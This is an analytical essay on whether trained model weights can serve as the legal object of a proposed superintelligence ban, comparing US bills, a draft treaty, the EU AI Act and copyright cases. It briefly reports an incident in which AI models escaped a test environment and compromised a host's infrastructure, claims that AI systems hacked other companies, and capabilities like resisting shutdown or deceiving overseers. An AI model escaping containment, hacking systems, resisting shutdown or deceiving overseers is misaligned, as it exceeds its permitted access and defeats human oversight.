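# Trained weights as the legal object of a superintelligence prohibition

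## What trained weights are and what a ban must name

A superintelligence prohibition is a proposed law or treaty that would forbid people to build artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. Its drafters have to choose its legal object, meaning the thing the rule names and to which its duties, offences and remedies attach. One candidate is a model's trained weights, the numerical parameters that training sets inside a neural network and that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. Developers keep these numbers in a file, and a legislature could make it an offence to create, hold or pass on such a file. It could instead ban the running system that operators build around the file, or the whole operation that produces and runs it, including the company, the data centre and the training runs.

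### The call for a prohibition

The best-known demand for such a law leaves the choice open. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence in which the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want the prohibition to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched the statement on 22 October 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan. By late July 2026, 71,390 people had signed.

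The sentence names an activity, development, and describes it by its result, without identifying a file, a model, a system or a company. The institute's documents also describe that result differently. The context paragraph above the statement describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers to "most cognitive tasks". An AI that outperformed every human on two thirds of cognitive tasks would fit the press release's description but not the context paragraph's.

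This is a minor fault in a public appeal meant to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said in Hardin's release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. But other signatories do want a statute. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, the former UK Defence Secretary Lord Browne urges Britain to prohibit the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states for a global ban, but he also does not specify what the offence would attach to. Legislators must specify this, and in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary of their US bill, Sanders and Casar name "an artificial intelligence system".

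### How training produces the weights

A neural network is a fixed arrangement of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers by which it multiplies. Before training they are close to random, and so is the output. To train a language model, software cuts a large body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and feeds them to the network. At each position the network produces a probability for every possible next token. The software compares these probabilities with the token that really comes next and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the network gave the true token a low probability. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In the simplest version the rule is

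w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Training repeats this update a very large number of times. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of open Japanese models, gives figures for a fairly small network of 8.59 billion parameters. Its developers ran 3 million updates over about 6.3 trillion tokens, then another 500,000 over about 4.2 trillion tokens from a mixture with more mathematics and code. Each update in the first phase therefore used some 2 million tokens and changed billions of numbers at once. No engineer picks the value of any weight, and nobody can tell what the network can do by reading the weights, so testers have to run it to find out.

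Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. Training now runs through several stages, each starting from a checkpoint of the one before, and the final model is the last of many checkpoints. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers a family of six open models and describes these stages for the smallest, which has about 0.9 billion parameters. Pre-training covered 5.03 trillion tokens, and mid-training added about 0.6 trillion more, with much longer passages of text. In post-training the developers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to whether the model's answers earn a reward. They alternated between mathematics and coding because their mathematics recipe, applied to a late mid-training checkpoint, had made the model's outputs lose their variety. A drafter who writes "the trained weights" into a statute has to account for the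 many sets of weights a developer holds for what the public regards as one model, some of which may be lawful even when later ones are not.

### What the file holds, and what it takes to run it

A checkpoint is a collection of large tables of numbers, called tensors, each with a name and a shape. Its size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. A model with 10^12 parameters at two bytes each takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive.

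Real files can be even smaller for their parameter count, because developers often store weights at lower precision. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the largest open-weight release (one whose weights anyone can download) at the time of its survey. The weights became public on 26 July 2026. The chipmaker AMD (2026) counted 497,220 tensors in the checkpoint, which holds about 2.78 trillion parameters in 1.56 terabytes. That is roughly four and a half bits per parameter. At two bytes each, the same parameters would need about 5.6 terabytes.

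The file does nothing by itself. To use it, an operator needs:

- the architecture, a specification of how the tensors fit together (for Kimi K3, 93 layers, nearly all of them with 896 "expert" sub-networks, of which 16 process any given token);
- a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbered tokens the network accepts. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide for Kimi K2 Thinking on TensorRT LLM* has operators switch on a special setting so that the serving software works with that model's custom one;
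- serving software, which loads the weights, takes in requests and returns outputs;
- processors with enough fast memory for the weights and for the intermediate results of each request.

The main hardware demand is memory. Each token uses only 16 experts in a layer, but different tokens use different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded. AMD spread Kimi K3 over eight of its data-centre processors. Each held about 191 gibibytes of weights and would need about 14 more for working memory to handle a one-million-token input. *Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a guide from the open-source serving project vLLM, covers an older trillion-parameter model from Kimi K3's developer. It gives 16 processors as the smallest practical installation for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

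This contrast both hinders and helps enforcement. A person can hide or carry the weights of a very large model as easily as a film collection, but cannot run them at full precision and length on a laptop. But anyone who has both the file and a suitable server needs little further help from the original developer if the architecture is public. On 27 July 2026, one day after Kimi K3's weights came out, AMD published working instructions for running the model, which it had already tested on a full set of 1,319 school-level mathematics problems.

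The weights are the numbers, the model is the weights together with the architecture needed to run them, and the system is the deployed model together with its tools, permissions, computing resources and scaffold (the software that manages its prompts, memory and repeated attempts). The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction. Under Recital 97, models are "essential components of AI systems" but become systems only with further components, such as a user interface. Recital 102 lists the weights, the information on architecture and the information on usage as separate items that a developer may make public. An AI agent, which acts through software tools, will usually count as a system under the Act because, according to European Commission guidance, it usually has an interface.

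### What a legal object does

Drug law shows how a legal object works. When a statute bans possession of a named substance, the prosecutor must prove that the powder in the bag is that substance. Anyone who knowingly possesses it has committed the offence, even if nobody takes the drug, and the police can seize and destroy it. A law against drunk driving bans conduct instead, so having a bottle of whisky on the passenger seat does not violate it, and destroying the bottle would not remedy a violation.

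A superintelligence ban would take on a similar shape from whatever its drafters name.

| Legal object | What the prosecutor must prove | Whom the law can reach | When the offence is complete | What officials can seize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | This file is of the banned kind, and the accused made, held or transferred it | Developers, hosting companies, thieves, people who download a copy | When the file exists or changes hands, even if nobody runs it | Every copy they can find |
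| System | The deployed combination has the banned capability | Whoever assembles or operates it | When someone puts the parts together or switches them on | Servers, software, accounts, and the weights inside |
| Operation | An organisation is pursuing a banned course of development | The company, its managers, perhaps its funders | When the work starts, possibly before any banned weights exist | Chips, facilities, records |

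An incident in July 2026 showed how much the choice of legal object can matter. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* shows that two reporting laws were a poor fit for this incident. The EU AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but its definition of a serious incident was written with AI systems in mind. Only the clause on serious harm to property plausibly applied, and that seems to mean physical property, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report. OpenAI reported anyway, and the European Commission's non-binding guidelines do extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches. California's SB 53 requires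 reports only for incidents involving a "frontier model", one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and nobody outside the company can confirm from public data whether the internal model mainly responsible was above that threshold. The institute recommends attaching the Californian duty to the developer, so that it would cover incidents with any of a frontier developer's foundation models.

These are reporting duties, and regulators can interpret them broadly in light of their purpose. A criminal court has less freedom to do so when a defendant faces prison, so a badly chosen legal object would probably do more damage in a ban than it did here.

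A ban should also specify when it applies. The EU's duties for model providers apply once a provider places a model on the market, and Recital 97 excludes models used before then solely for research, development and prototyping. This makes sense in a law about products, but in a prohibition it would let a developer lawfully create what the ban is meant to prevent, as long as it never sold the model. An offence that attaches to weights can be complete as soon as the training software saves the checkpoint.

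### The case for weights

Supporters of weights as the legal object can rest their case on three claims, each of which needs testing.

Supporters of a ban on trained weights can argue that weights are a definite thing. A checkpoint has exact contents, and an inspector can compare two files byte for byte to see whether they are identical. A system has no such fixed boundary, since its operator can add a tool or rewrite the scaffold in an afternoon. SB 53 already treats weights as something that can be stolen, and includes the theft of a frontier model's weights among its reportable incidents, though only where death or injury results. However, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, warns that an agreement confined to machine learning might encourage researchers to invent methods that escape its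 definitions. A ban on trained weights could have the same effect, because it would not cover a technology that stores its abilities some other way.

Large models are trained in long runs on expensive hardware, and an inspector can estimate the amount of computation from the number of processors and the days they ran. Developers make this estimate themselves. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model built for a South Korean government project. Its developers started from about 70 days on 512 NVIDIA processors, or some 860,000 processor-hours, and chose an architecture to fit that amount of computation. Lawmakers who set compute thresholds rely on the same quantity, but it measures the effort that went into the weights, and the EU AI Act calls it only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

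US regulators have already defined weights as an item the law can control. In January 2025 the US government created an export-control category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain closed-weight models (models whose developers do not publish the weights). This is a precedent for naming weights and restricting their movement. It is a weaker precedent for outlawing their existence, because an export control governs where an item may go and presumes that someone may lawfully own it.

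The main objection is that the same weights can do far more once an operator adds tools, computing time and many parallel copies. Developers already exploit added computing time, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists greater computing power when generating outputs among the growing sources of improvement in AI.

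## What the proposed bans name: systems, models or parameters

The texts closest to a superintelligence ban are bills and drafts, none of them in force. The main one is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would ban AI systems. A 2025 Senate bill would set up a federal testing programme for such systems, and a draft treaty from the same year would limit the computation used in training. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, names weights in its definition of a model, though it is not a ban.

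### How the 2026 bill defines superintelligence

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill treats an AI system as superintelligent on either of two grounds. One is that its cognitive ability is greater than a human's, and the other is that it has "sufficient capabilities" to plan how to destroy or disempower humanity and to carry out the plan.

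The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed the first ground in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. The table compares their 3 September summary with their 23 September release, as reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| Element | Summary, 3 September | Release, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "match or exceed" human performance | "exceeds" human performance |
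| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Threat to humanity | Can plan and execute its disempowerment | Can "destroy or disempower" it |
| Threat to government | "overthrowing or undermining" it | "overthrowing" it |
| Systems short of the mark | Included if they "can easily be modified to exhibit" the capability | Not mentioned |

The loss of "match" is the biggest change. The summary would have made it illegal to build an AI that equalled people across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly what researchers mean by artificial general intelligence. "Most domains" is also a higher bar than "a broad range", though applying it requires someone to list and count the domains. "Overthrow" is narrower than "undermine", since a system that floods an election with false news might be said to undermine a government, but hardly to overthrow it.

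The release omits the words about easy modification, but the bill apparently includes them. Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, a detailed Spanish-language account of the introduced text, reports that the definition still covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach the banned capabilities. This part of the definition comes closest to banning weights. A model in storage, with no tools attached and nobody running it, doesn't outperform humans at anything, but it could fall within the definition if it could easily be turned into a superintelligent system, though what counts as "easily" is a separate problem.

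### Precursor capabilities

The bill also bans systems that are not superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. In Teknófilo's account they are the capacity to:

- accelerate AI research substantially;
- gain access to protected infrastructure without permission;
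- resist being shut down;
- help people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- improve itself autonomously;
- deceive people in order to escape their oversight.

Any one of these makes a system illegal, but they depend on the weights to different degrees. Help with weapons is the closest to a property of the weights, since a model can give dangerous advice through a plain text window. Breaking into infrastructure requires a network connection and some software tools, and a model can resist shutdown only if its operator has given it some control over the computers it runs on. Suppose two companies hold identical weights, and one runs them as a chatbot while the other gives them a command line and internet access. Only the second company has a system that can break into anything, so a ban on systems could apply to that company alone, while a ban on weights would have to treat both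 companies alike.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The announcement included systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban on superintelligence. The introduced bill puts such abilities in a separate category, which can be enforced without a clear idea of what superintelligence is. A prosecutor could show that a system had resisted shutdown in a test without proving anything about its abilities in most domains of human thought.

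### The acts the bill forbids

The sponsors' releases mention only developing and deploying, but journalists who describe the bill itself list more activities. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds acquiring and distributing superintelligent systems. For systems with a precursor characteristic, Reason lists developing, possessing, funding and deploying, and deployment includes use inside the company.

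The reference to internal use closes a gap in laws that apply only once a product reaches the market, such as the EU's rules for model providers. The reference to funding extends the offence to investors, who may never handle a file or a server, and so covers part of what a ban on whole operations would.

Possession is the act that matters most for the choice of legal object. Someone who possesses a switched-off AI system has hardware and files, and the weights are the files that took months of computation to produce. A possession offence would therefore reach weights in practice, even though the bill names systems. But the prosecutor would have to prove what the system can do. If the police found only a file on a disk, an expert would have to build a working system around it for the court, and the defence could argue that the defendant never possessed that system.

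### The pause and the powers to destroy

Unlike the permanent ban, the temporary pause applies to "advanced" AI, which Teknófilo describes as AI whose training used at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. The government would adjust this threshold each year. The number of operations used to train the weights stays the same whatever tools an operator later adds. How to count the operations is a matter for the rules on training compute.

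During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, except to remove a precursor capability or make the system inoperative. (Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model.) Developers could not deploy advanced models they had not yet released. The pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had adopted safety rules requiring developers to submit their plans, undergo audits and obtain approval before each release.

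"Modify" is ambiguous. Because it appears alongside training and fine-tuning, which both change the weights, a court might read it as covering only changes to weights. A company could then keep adding tools and memory to a model it had already released. The word "system" supports a broader reading, under which the changes operators routinely make to a model's instructions or search tool could also break the law.

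The bill's remedies raise a similar difficulty. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". Teknófilo reports that models with precursor capabilities must be isolated from the internet, followed by 30 days to verify that the capability is gone, after which the model must become inoperative. Companies that break the law could lose their authorisation and forfeit assets and intellectual property, so that officials can eliminate the systems and equipment involved.

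An operator can make a system inoperative by turning off the servers. The weights remain, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can start the system again, so an operator can comply with a remedy aimed at the system without removing the danger. Forfeiture of intellectual property would probably cover the developer's own copies of the weights, but not a copy that someone had already stolen or downloaded. The bill could partly address this by expressly ordering the destruction of weights, which would require a way to verify deletion.

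### The 2025 Senate bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) is much less severe. Its text, as congress.wiki reproduces it, sets up a secure testing and evaluation programme that would supply Congress with "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for federal oversight. Superintelligence is one of the things the programme would study. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* paraphrases the definition as AI that can do all of the following:

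- work autonomously for long stretches in settings without fixed limits;
- "match or exceed" people at mental work in most fields;
- possibly alter itself so as to escape human control.

S. 2938 requires all three of its conditions to hold, whereas either of the two grounds in the 2026 bill is enough. A system that outperformed every living scientist but only answered questions would be superintelligent under the 2026 bill and arguably not under S. 2938. S. 2938 is wider in another respect, because "match or exceed" covers AI at the human level.

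The condition of autonomous operation suits a system better than a set of weights, because a model works autonomously for days only when a scaffold keeps feeding it new inputs and carries out the actions it selects. Yet S. 2938's definition of an AI system begins with "a particular model", so the word "system" in that bill can cover a model on its own. The EU AI Act distinguishes AI systems from models. Replacing one law's definition of "AI system" with another's could therefore change what a ban covers, even if the wording of the offence stayed the same.

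S. 2938 uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the 2026 bill, to identify the advanced systems whose developers have duties under the programme. Developers who breach these duties would face a daily fine. The programme would also develop containment protocols and examine options for the most extreme cases, including nationalisation.

The two bills also handle deception differently. S. 2938 counts "scheming behavior", such as deceiving operators or hiding true capabilities, as an adverse incident, so it concerns deception that has occurred. Under the 2026 bill, the capacity to deceive is enough to make a system illegal. Investigators can read the records an incident leaves, but to establish a capacity they must predict what a system would do in circumstances that may never have arisen. A loose definition of superintelligence is workable in S. 2938 because officials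 would mostly use it to decide what to study, but it would be a much more serious problem in an offence with a 20-year maximum sentence.

### A definition that names weights

The Great American AI Act discussion draft defines a model as a "set of parameter values or weights". Of the texts compared here, this is the plainest description of what a weights ban would need to name. It leaves out tools, interfaces and hardware, and it applies equally to a model on a server and a copy stored offline.

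Taken literally, the definition also refers to a particular collection of numbers. Fine-tuning a model produces a different collection, and so does storing it at lower precision to save space, which changes nearly every number in the file but may barely affect what the model can do. If a law only attaches duties to a product, an official can treat the altered copy as a new version and continue to apply those duties. A ban would have to specify whether it still covers the altered copy, because otherwise the accused could escape liability by rounding the numbers.

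The draft's definition of a model contains no test of danger either. A weights ban could adopt it almost unchanged, but the drafters would still have to specify which models are illegal, and that is most of the work.

### A treaty that limits training

The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty is meant to postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, which could take decades. The commentary describes superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". This would fail as a criminal definition, because a developer could avoid liability by pointing to one task at which some person still did better.

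Under the treaty, however, compute determines when states must act, rather than that description of superintelligence. The treaty caps the compute that anyone may use to train a model and sets a separate cap for post-training. The description explains why the caps exist. To check whether a developer has broken the rules, an inspector has to measure computation but not intelligence.

The separate cap on post-training matters because a ban on large training runs leaves existing models in place. Without the post-training cap, a developer could take weights that were lawful under the main cap and make them far more capable with extended reinforcement learning. The two caps alone do not cover the gains an operator can get from finished weights by running them for longer or giving them better tools.

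The caps also apply to an activity, training. Weights from a large run that ended before the treaty took effect would not breach a training cap just by existing, and copying them would not be training. If the parties wanted those weights deleted, they would need a further rule that covered them.

The drafters accept a rule that stops many harmless models, provided it also stops the first fatal one, because of how they see the danger. They start from the argument in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction, and they add that even a 10 per cent chance of this would call for a response from governments. People who think extinction is far less likely will see the same caps as a heavy burden with very little benefit.

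### Definitions by outcome

The second ground in the 2026 bill, the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, comes close to defining superintelligence by the harm it causes, which criminal lawyers would distrust. If a statute defined superintelligence as AI that causes human extinction, nobody could prove an offence before the extinction, and no court would exist afterwards. Disempowerment has a milder form of the same defect, because no prosecutors would remain in office after an AI overthrew the government. Such a definition also gives developers no usable warning, since they cannot tell when they start a training run whether they are breaking the law.

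None of the texts compared here is as crude as this. The first reply to the objection is that, under the 2026 bill, the offence would be complete once a system had "sufficient capabilities", whether or not it had used them, just as a bomb is illegal before it goes off. This moves the trigger earlier but leaves the problem of proof. A laboratory can test an explosive by detonating a sample, but an evaluator cannot test whether an AI is able to disempower humanity by letting it try. The evidence would have to come from partial tests, and experts would disagree about how far the results apply to the real world. Teknófilo also asks how the bill would measure a dangerous capability before it causes harm, and concludes that the boundary would depend on evaluations.

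A British private member's bill names a smaller outcome that is more familiar to lawyers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it would curb AI able to cause serious damage to national security through its "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Courts already deal with damage to national security, and an AI could circumvent one authority on one occasion, under observation, without anyone dying. But the test depends partly on the authorities. A model that could get round a poorly defended ministry might fail against a well-defended one, so the same weights could become lawful after the government improved its security. The bill is unlikely to pass, since private members' bills rarely become law.

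The British bill also provides for monitoring and restricting precursors, which is a further reply to the objection. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, takes the same approach in its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, written with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Testers can observe precursors while there is still time to act, but the link between precursors and superintelligence rests on a forecast. If a precursor is anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, much ordinary progress in AI might qualify.

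Compute caps such as those in MIRI's treaty answer the objection best on timing, because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it begins, but they don't measure danger directly. The objection therefore defeats a definition by outcome only where that definition is the sole trigger. In the 2026 bill, the precursors and the pause would cover most early cases, and the clause on disempowerment would seldom be needed.

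### Whether the bill bans AI already in use

Two months after the bill was introduced, Del Schlangen argued in Reason that it would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories develop today. The argument relies on the sponsors' own description of current models. The first precursor the bill lists is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. In the release that accompanied the bill, the sponsors wrote that people have learned in recent months that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. If the sponsors are right, current models have precursor characteristics, and anyone who possesses such a model would be breaking the law.

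Schlangen also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but Schlangen points out that no adverb qualifies "automate".

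The criticism is largely right about the text, though it reads "automate" as broadly as possible. To automate a process can mean to take over some of its steps or to run all of it without people, and current models do the first. US courts sometimes resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, which would support the second meaning. Casar's statement in the same release also supports it, since he said the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The hacking trait is harder to defend in this way, because the sponsors' announcement of 3 September cited admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems.

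Neither sponsor appears to have answered Schlangen directly. The closest either has come is a statement Casar made before the criticism, on the day the bill was introduced. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the medical breakthroughs the technology might bring. The pause does apply only above 10^25 operations, but the ban on precursors depends on what a system can do, so his statement does not answer the complaint about them. The bill itself contains a better answer, since a developer who removes the forbidden capability within the time allowed can apparently keep the model. How much this provision helps depends largely on whether anyone can remove such a capability and prove it.

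The sponsors may want the result Schlangen complains about. Casar promises in a statement to halt dangerous capabilities "immediately", which makes little sense if no existing model has them.

The penalties make the uncertainty more serious. According to Teknófilo, decision-makers at authorised companies, and people outside such companies, would face up to 20 years in prison if they recklessly violated the relevant provisions. Other employees would face a ten-year ban from working in the industry, with review and possible exemptions for whistleblowers. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known serious risk. Because developers can find out what a new model can do only by testing it, any executive who approves a larger training run takes some risk of producing a banned system. Schlangen objects to the recklessness standard for similar reasons, but a rule limited to intentional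 violations would excuse every laboratory that created a dangerous model by accident, which is the case the sponsors fear most.

Some people who share the sponsors' fears don't fully support their proposal. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, for example, credited Sanders and Casar with confronting the issue but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

### After the November elections

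The bill was unlikely from the start to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and Tom's Guide reports that it remains in committee. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

Casar has already turned to a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, which Reason reports, he called a "skinny bill" against it "a really important priority" for the new Congress and thought it might win Republican support. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred back to the September bill, but that bill uses the term only once and does not define it. The ban would also change the legal object again, to a course of work that runs through many successive models, none of which would have to be illegal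 on its own.

### What a weights clause would look like

None of the texts contains an offence that names weights. The following sentence is an illustration only and comes from no bill or treaty:

> No person may knowingly create, possess or transfer a set of trained weights that, when run, can exceed human cognitive performance across most domains.

The verbs are the least problematic part of the wording because together they cover developers, thieves and people who download a copy. "Set of trained weights" is clear until someone alters the weights, so a real statute would need another clause on altered copies. "Most domains" has the same counting problem as the 2026 bill.

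The word "knowingly" would give laboratories a reason not to test their models, because a developer who never tests a model does not know what it can do. Replacing it with "recklessly" removes that incentive but brings back the complaint that executives cannot tell in advance what a training run will produce.

Most of the dispute is over the words "when run". Hardly any weights would meet the test if they were run on one processor for a few seconds with no tools. A thousand copies of the same weights might meet it easily if they worked together for a month with internet access and software that checks their results. If the clause covers every possible way of running the weights, no developer could be sure that an existing model is lawful, because a better scaffold might appear next year. If the drafter removes the words, the clause bans a file for what it does by itself, but a file does nothing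 until it is run.

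## Whether the law can treat weights as a thing

An offence of possessing weights makes sense only if a person can possess them. Strictly speaking, only the drive that stores the weights is tangible, even though weights take up space on it and a thief can carry them out of a building. But courts and legislators have begun to treat AI models as objects that people can import, hold and destroy.

### The drive, the file and the numbers

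The word "weights" can refer to three objects, and a statute could mention any of them.

| Object | What it is | What the law can do with it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | The drive or memory chip that stores the weights | Officials can seize it like a car or a gun | Copies on other drives are unaffected |
| File | One stored copy of the weights | A person can hold, send, copy or delete it | The drafter must decide whether an altered copy counts |
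| Numbers | The sequence of values, wherever anyone records it | A court can use it to identify a file | Nobody can possess or destroy a number |

A ban on the drives that store weights would punish people for hardware they have never seen. A developer that rents cloud storage usually doesn't know which drives hold its checkpoint, since the provider may split the file across machines, keep duplicates and move them when hardware fails. The same drives may also hold other customers' data. A server running the model holds another copy in its processors' memory, and that copy is lost when the power goes off.

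A ban on the numbers themselves would be even stranger. The Kimi K3 checkpoint, at 1.56 terabytes, can be read as a single whole number about 3.8 trillion digits long, and that number will still exist after someone deletes the last copy of the file. The number can help identify a banned file, as a chemical formula helps identify a banned drug, but police enforce a drug ban by seizing the drug, while its formula stays in textbooks.

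This leaves the file as the best candidate. Traditional English property law seems to be an obstacle, because at common law people can possess only tangible things. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal refused to let a database manager keep a publisher's electronic database as security for unpaid fees.

### Whether a file can be an article

Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, relied on that case when the picture agency Getty Images sued it. The High Court's judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), examines in detail what weights are in law.

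Getty had dropped its claim that Stability copied its photographs during training, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, but it kept a claim about the finished model. UK copyright law forbids a business to import, possess or distribute an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights were such an article.

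Stability replied that an article must be tangible. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed. The Act does not define "article", so she took its meaning from the surrounding sections, under which storing a work "in any medium by electronic means" counts as copying it. If electronic storage produces a copy, an article that is a copy can be electronic too. When Parliament passed the Act in 1988, such copies were kept on floppy disks and magnetic tape, but she held that it also covers cloud storage because English courts generally read old statutes in the light of later technology. The older cases on possession did not help Stability because they concerned the common law, and she had to interpret the wording of this statute.

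The judge described the cloud as having "no physical instantiation", but cloud data is stored on drives in data centres. This technical error barely weakens her reasoning, which depends on the Act's purpose of protecting copyright owners however people store copies.

She also distinguished the file from the numbers it records. The relevant "making" was producing the "intangible record of that information", not creating the information itself, because the record is what enters the country.

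Getty still lost, because an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store its photographs. The judge contrasted the weights with the memory chip in *Sony v Ball* (2004), which was an infringing article for the fraction of a second when it held copied data. Stability's weights had changed through exposure to the photographs but had never held any of them.

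In case she was wrong about the law, she also considered how the model had reached British users. Stability had put several versions on Hugging Face, and British users may have downloaded them millions of times. Each download would have been an importation, but using the model through Stability's own website, DreamStudio, would not have been, because the weights stayed on servers abroad. By the same logic, a British ban on importing and possessing weights would leave people free to use a banned model hosted in another country.

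Her ruling may not stand. The National Archives' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* records that she gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point on which she thought reasonable lawyers could differ. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to put its case to the Court of Appeal. The finding that an article can be intangible favours Getty, and it could stand even if Getty wins on that point.

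### Whether weights contain what a model can reproduce

One week after the English judgment, a German court found that weights could contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The parties agreed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics but disagreed about what remained in the models afterwards.

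According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns, not specific texts, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. The court relied on computer-science research showing that training data can persist in a model's parameters, which GEMA called memorisation. It also considered ChatGPT's outputs, which reproduced long passages of song lyrics almost word for word in response to simple requests. The court considered these passages too long and complex to be a coincidence, and invented words at the beginning or end did not make the songs unrecognisable.

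OpenAI wanted GEMA to identify the parts of the model that held the lyrics, but the court did not require this. According to the law firm CMS, it did not matter that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters, as long as the model could reproduce them recognisably. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court applied this exception to the preparation of training data but not to training itself.

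The remedy concerned the models as stored objects. According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. Since the court had found that the models contained the lyrics, the order seems to bar OpenAI from storing the unaltered weights on servers there.

OpenAI has appealed. In April, Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported the company's complaint that the judges had misunderstood how models work. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, by the legal commentator Jakub Wyczik, argues that the court stretched "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope. On 31 July 2026 the same Munich chamber ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. That decision was also open to appeal when Groove's *Musik-KI-Anbieter Suno vor Gericht* (2026)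 reported it.

The evidence against Suno was less direct. According to the court's announcement, republished as DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO*, GEMA entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, but gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. GEMA could therefore argue that any match in the music came from the model. Suno replied that such detailed prompts had narrowed the range of possible outputs, so GEMA was partly responsible for the similarity.

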